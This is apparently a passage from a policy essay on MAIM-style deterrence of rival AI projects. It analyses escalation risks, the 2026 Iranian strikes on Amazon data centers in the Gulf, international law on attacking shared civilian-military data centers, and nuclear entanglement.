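The victim may still prefer a corrupted finder to a working one, because without sabotage the rival might have struck anyway and disarmed the victim. But the victim does best if the rival loses confidence in the finder before a crisis begins. Quieter submarines can achieve this openly, because the rival's commanders would see the finder's poor results at sea and learn not to rely on it.

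A corrupted system might also raise false alarms. If it reported missile submarines gathering near the coast, a government already expecting war might think an attack was starting. Stanislav Petrov correctly distrusted his warning system in 1983, but another officer might believe a false alarm, especially if the software had performed well for years. Discovering the corruption during a crisis could be almost as dangerous, because the government might fear that its nuclear command network was also compromised and launch while it still could.

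A saboteur cannot rehearse any of this, because it does not know which other systems will receive the submarine finder's reports or how much the operators of those systems will trust the reports. A state that sabotages military software could lower the risk by avoiding anything connected to nuclear warning or launch, but a submarine finder is likely to have such connections. A corrupted hacking tool that acts on its own could misidentify its target and shut down a hospital or a power company in a country outside the conflict.

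## Escalation from attacks on shared civilian and military infrastructure

Hospitals and armies can also rent computers from the same company. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, might run a bank's payments, a hospital's records and a military AI system in one building. A state that destroyed the building to stop the AI system would also destroy the computers that the bank and the hospital rely on.

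### The Gulf data center strikes

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" both and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting such commercial data centers.

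*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centers into availability zones, which are far enough apart that one fire or flood should not stop every zone. Two of the three zones in the UAE were still badly impaired on March 3, according to Nation Thailand.

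In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones or only in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones, more than Amazon had designed its services to withstand. According to a company statement quoted in Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026), most customers had resumed work in other regions by using backups or copying data they could still reach. A military project that expected sabotage would probably keep copies elsewhere, so a similar strike might destroy a small company's records without destroying the submarine-finding AI.

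Accounts differ on whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. Iran's Fars news agency said the attack was deliberate and meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed the data center or had a different target. Fars's claim is weak evidence because Iran had reason to present an accident as a success. The stated purpose is also doubtful, since bombing a data center is a poor way to find out who uses it.

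Nobody has shown publicly that any armed force was using the three sites. The US military does rent computing from Amazon, and news organizations reported that it used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence work during the war. But Just Security points out that American rules normally require cloud contractors to keep government data in the United States or on American bases. If armed forces used the Gulf sites at all, they were more likely running AI close to the fighting than storing secrets.

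RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew of any military use, and suggests that Iran wanted to disrupt daily life and damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* offers the simpler explanation that Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the two countries, and large, undefended data centers were easy to hit.

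Iran's enemies also hit data centers. On March 11, a missile struck a data center belonging to the Iranian state bank Bank Sepah while it was processing military salaries, according to The Jerusalem Post. Iran's military command called this an "illegitimate and uncommon action" that forced Iran to target economic interests linked to the United States and Israel, ARY News reported in *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026). Iran had already hit Amazon ten days before the Bank Sepah strike. Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Strikes* describes an attack on a data center at Sharif University that supports Iranian AI work. The Sharif attack is the closest of these strikes to an attack on a rival's AI program.

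These events are weak evidence of what would follow an attack in peacetime. Iran was already firing at its neighbors, so nobody can tell how much the data center strikes added to the conflict. *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thought it unclear whether the strikes counted as escalation. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data center in peacetime might start a war.

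### The law during a war

In war, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, present use or intended future use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Just Security explains that a contract between Amazon and an army does not make every Amazon building a target. The particular data center must be serving the armed forces or be almost certain to do so later. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

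This makes timing important for a narrow AI project. A data center can be a target while it is training, updating or running a military system, but not merely because it trained one before the war. The building that produced a submarine finder could therefore lose its status as a target once the navy had moved the finished model to its own computers. Attacking earlier raises a different problem, because the military advantage must be more than hypothetical and the finder may never work. A laboratory that the navy owns would qualify more easily than a rented data center. In the earlier example, a program that the intelligence service flagged had only a 7.5 percent chance of being dangerous, which would hardly justify treating a civilian building as military.

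Even when the target is a military objective, the rule of proportionality forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce the harm. Lawyers disagree about how these rules apply to a building that soldiers and civilians share. Suppose it holds 1,000 servers and the navy uses 50. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building is a military objective and that the attacker can ignore damage to the other 950 servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count damage to any server that the attacker could identify as purely civilian. It would also expect the attacker to use a more precise method if one were feasible, such as a cyber operation that cut off only the navy.

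Under both views, the attacker has to consider foreseeable indirect harm, such as patients who die because a hospital loses its systems, but could disregard inconvenience, such as people being unable to open their banking apps for a day. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of civilian data is itself damage. If the navy keeps copies of its model at four sites, destroying one brings little military advantage, so even moderate harm to civilians might be excessive.

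Moffet and Travers take a stricter view in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* and consider the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. They argue that even if armed forces had been using the data centers, bombing them might have been indiscriminate, because a bomb can't destroy military data and spare civilian data on the same machines. Just Security agrees that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no present or planned military use, but says there is too little public information to judge the strikes if the sites did have such a use.

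Moffet and Travers's position is persuasive for a data center that serves mostly civilians, but by itself it would let an army protect its AI by hosting it beside a hospital's records. They therefore also want governments to keep military and civilian data centers physically separate, just as governments would keep a munitions factory out of a residential area. South Korea has done this with a dedicated military data center. When North Korea attacked that center in 2017, civilian services were unaffected, according to Just Security.

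### The law in peacetime

MAIM's threats also apply in peacetime, when Article 2(4) of the UN Charter generally bars states from threatening or using force against each other. The main exceptions are action that the Security Council authorizes and self-defense, which Article 51 permits "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept self-defense against an imminent attack.

The classic test of imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces destroyed it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An unfinished submarine finder meets none of these conditions, because the danger is years away and the threatened navy has other ways to respond.

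The American and British governments interpret imminence more broadly, and some lawyers would let a state act at its last opportunity to prevent an attack. This argument has some force for AI, because a model becomes much harder to destroy once its owner has copied it. But it applies only if the rival intends to attack, and building a tool does not prove that intent. Israel made a similar argument about Osirak in 1981, saying that it had to bomb the site before the reactor started operating because a later raid could have spread radiation. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

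Governments do not always enforce this law, as the muted reaction to Israel's 2007 attack in Syria showed. The law may matter more after an attack, when other governments decide whether to support the victim.

The Charter also bans threats, so MAIM has a legal problem even if nobody carries out an attack. The International Court of Justice reasoned in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. Under that reasoning, a public policy of bombing rivals' AI laboratories would probably be unlawful. Milder forms of sabotage are harder to classify. International law has no general ban on espionage, and secretly corrupting a model might not amount to force, though many lawyers think Stuxnet was a use of force because it broke machines. An operation that falls short of force can still violate the other state's sovereignty. A state may sometimes respond to a rival's illegal act with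 measures that would otherwise be illegal, but no treaty prohibits an AI that finds submarines, so building one does not give a rival that right.

### How a limited attack could spread

An attacker that wanted to disable one project could easily cause more harm than it intended. RUSI observes that most governments do not know in detail which essential services depend on which data centers. A foreign attacker would usually know less, because cloud providers do not publish customer lists and can move work between sites. Moffet and Travers recall that a fire at one data center in Strasbourg in 2021 took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. If an attack on a shared data center stopped a water plant or an emergency service and people died, the victim's leaders would find it hard not to retaliate, whatever the attacker had intended.

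The harm could also reach countries outside the dispute. UNIDIR warns that a state may want to attack servers in neutral countries to cut off its enemy's cloud services. According to Just Security, an Israeli intelligence unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Bombing those servers would have meant attacking a NATO member. In 2025 Microsoft cut off the unit's access to its cloud services, so a provider can sometimes interrupt a military project without violence. A Chinese company would probably find it much harder to refuse the Chinese armed forces.

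The attacker may also be wrong about what a data center is used for, and the victim may misread the purpose of the attack. Suppose a data center hosts both an AI system that locates submarines and software that schedules military transport. If an attack disables it, the victim's generals may conclude that the attacker is delaying their troops before an invasion. They could respond by sending ships to sea and dispersing missile launchers, and the attacker might then mistake these precautions for preparations to strike.

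A government may also retaliate against the wrong country. In Bahrain, observers agreed that Iran had sent the drone but disagreed about its target. With covert sabotage, even the attacker's identity may be uncertain. Suppose a training run fails, and investigators see a 60 percent chance that the main rival was responsible, a 20 percent chance that another state was, and a 20 percent chance of an ordinary fault. If the government retaliates against the main rival, there is a 40 percent chance that the rival is innocent and will regard the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

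The most serious danger comes from damage to systems that serve nuclear forces. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment examines entanglement, the links between nuclear and nonnuclear forces, such as missiles that can carry either kind of warhead and satellites that support both kinds of operation. He argues that nonnuclear weapons can increasingly threaten shared systems for command, communication and intelligence, even far from the fighting. For example, an enemy might attack American early-warning satellites in a conventional war because they watch for nuclear missiles but can also help defend against conventional ones.

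*Escalation through Entanglement* describes three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear use:

- **Crisis instability.** The victim fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces and considers using them first.
- **Misinterpreted warning.** The victim believes that the attacker is preparing a nuclear strike, although the attacker wanted only a conventional advantage.
- **The damage-limitation window.** The victim fears losing its ability to limit the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war, for example by destroying enemy missiles before launch, and feels pressure to act while it still can.

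There is no public evidence that any country runs its nuclear command system in an ordinary commercial data center. But Kahn reports that Pentagon networks linking forces and sensors use the same commercial infrastructure as banks, and a foreign attacker might not know which systems have nuclear functions.

An AI system for finding submarines may be entangled with nuclear forces even if it has its own building, because an attack on Chinese sonar software could make Beijing fear for its own missile submarines. This is an inference from Acton's work, which did not cover AI laboratories. It suggests that the projects a nuclear power has most reason to attack, those that threaten its submarines or launchers, may also be the most dangerous to attack.

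### Commercial clouds and isolated bases

Where the rival locates a narrow project affects who would suffer from an attack and how the rival would probably see the attack. The table's entries are inferences, except for those in the legal row.

| | Commercial cloud | Isolated military site |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | Anyone who depends on the same data center | Mostly soldiers and military staff |
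| Confidence in the target | Low, because customers are secret and work can move | High that it is military, lower that it is dangerous |
| Effect on the project | Perhaps none, if the work moves elsewhere | Larger, if irreplaceable data or equipment is there |
| Status in war | Disputed | Usually a lawful target |
| Likely view of the victim | An attack on its economy and public | An attack on its armed forces |

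Where a project is housed could change whether the attack rule favors an attack. Suppose a dangerous project would cause a loss of 100, an attack has an even chance of stopping it, and the loss from escalation is 10. The attack is worthwhile if the project is more than 20 percent likely to be dangerous. If housing the project at an isolated base doubles the loss from escalation to 20, the threshold rises to 40 percent. If running it on a commercial cloud instead triples that loss to 30 and halves the chance of success to 25 percent, the attack isn't worthwhile even if the project is certain to be dangerous, because it would prevent an expected loss of only 25.

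The isolated site is the better target in this example, but bombing it would still be an attack on a military base. The victim could almost certainly claim self-defense under Article 51. Its claim would be weaker after minor sabotage, since the International Court of Justice has held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. The United States rejects that distinction and claims a right of self-defense against any unlawful use of force. An attacker that expects China to tolerate a small raid on a remote laboratory should therefore consider how the United States would respond to a similar raid on one of its own.

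These differences give governments a reason to hide narrow weapons projects among civilian customers. Moffet and Travers ask whether armies that share clouds with hospitals and schools may end up using civilians as a "digital shield". MAIM could strengthen that reason, because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centers that merely serve consumers. The shield would deter only attackers that care about the other customers or fear the reaction to harming them, and Iran's strikes suggest that some attackers do neither.

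### Remote data centers

Hendrycks and colleagues take their advice to build data centers in remote areas from the Cold War, when the superpowers placed missile silos far from major cities. Remote siting would have done little for most of the people affected in the Gulf, who lost services they were using from elsewhere. To protect such users, the government would have to move the military work onto separate computers. This should be fairly cheap for a small project, since Amazon already supplies the Pentagon with self-contained data centers that can be kept apart from civilian services. The main drawback, again, is that separation makes the military work easier for saboteurs to find.

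Remote sites are not always safe either. The first phase of Stargate UAE, a huge AI data center that OpenAI and other American companies are helping to build, is near Al Dhafra Air Base on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purportedly showed the construction site.

The Emirati government is rethinking the planned 26-square-kilometer campus that includes Stargate. Sources told Reuters that it will probably replace the campus with data centers across the country (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Officials are considering underground construction, and the redesign includes air defenses. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going ahead as planned.

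Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They want states to reach formal understandings not to fortify large data centers, because MAIM works only if the projects remain vulnerable. The Emirates' plans suggest that a government that has been attacked will try to protect its data centers before it considers the stability of a standoff, although the Emirates are responding to a war and were not trying to build superintelligence.

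### Declared threats

Iran's conduct after March is also a rough test of MAIM's other answer, an escalation ladder that both sides know in advance. On March 31, Iran threatened to target major American technology companies in the region if assassinations of Iranians continued. The next day a strike reportedly damaged an Amazon facility in Bahrain. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* notes that the Interior Ministry confirmed a fire at a company's site after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. The Revolutionary Guards then threatened to punish the companies "much more severely" if the killings continued, according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*.

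The warnings were public, and Iran seems to have carried out at least one of them, but they did not stop the American campaign. In July the United States was again bombing Iran every night, and Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles in retaliation for a strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation of this claim. Iran was much weaker than its enemy, and the war was about far more than data centers, so its failure to deter the United States does not show that an escalation ladder would fail between the United States and China.

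The episode shows how an attacker can blur its own message by changing its reasons. Iran said it carried out the March strikes to learn what the data centers did, the April strike as revenge for assassinations, and the July strike as revenge for the power plant. *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the Guards called the April attack their first against "espionage" firms. They had already claimed the March strikes on the same company. An American official could not have worked out from these statements what would keep the next data center safe.

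An escalation ladder for narrow projects would have to be clearer than MAIM's example, which ranks attacks mainly by method. The example also puts attacks on a data center on the same rung as attacks on the power plant that supplies it, even though the plant may also supply thousands of homes. A victim might care more about who was hurt than about the method. A cyberattack that crashed a hospital's systems could cause more anger than a missile that hit an empty naval laboratory, even though the missile is higher on the ladder.

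The deterring state could instead rank attacks by the harm they do to civilians and promise never to damage a commercial data center. This would reduce the danger of escalation, but a rival could then protect its submarine-finding AI by running it in one. If the state kept the right to sabotage only the rival's files in a shared data center, it would be relying on the covert methods that deter least.
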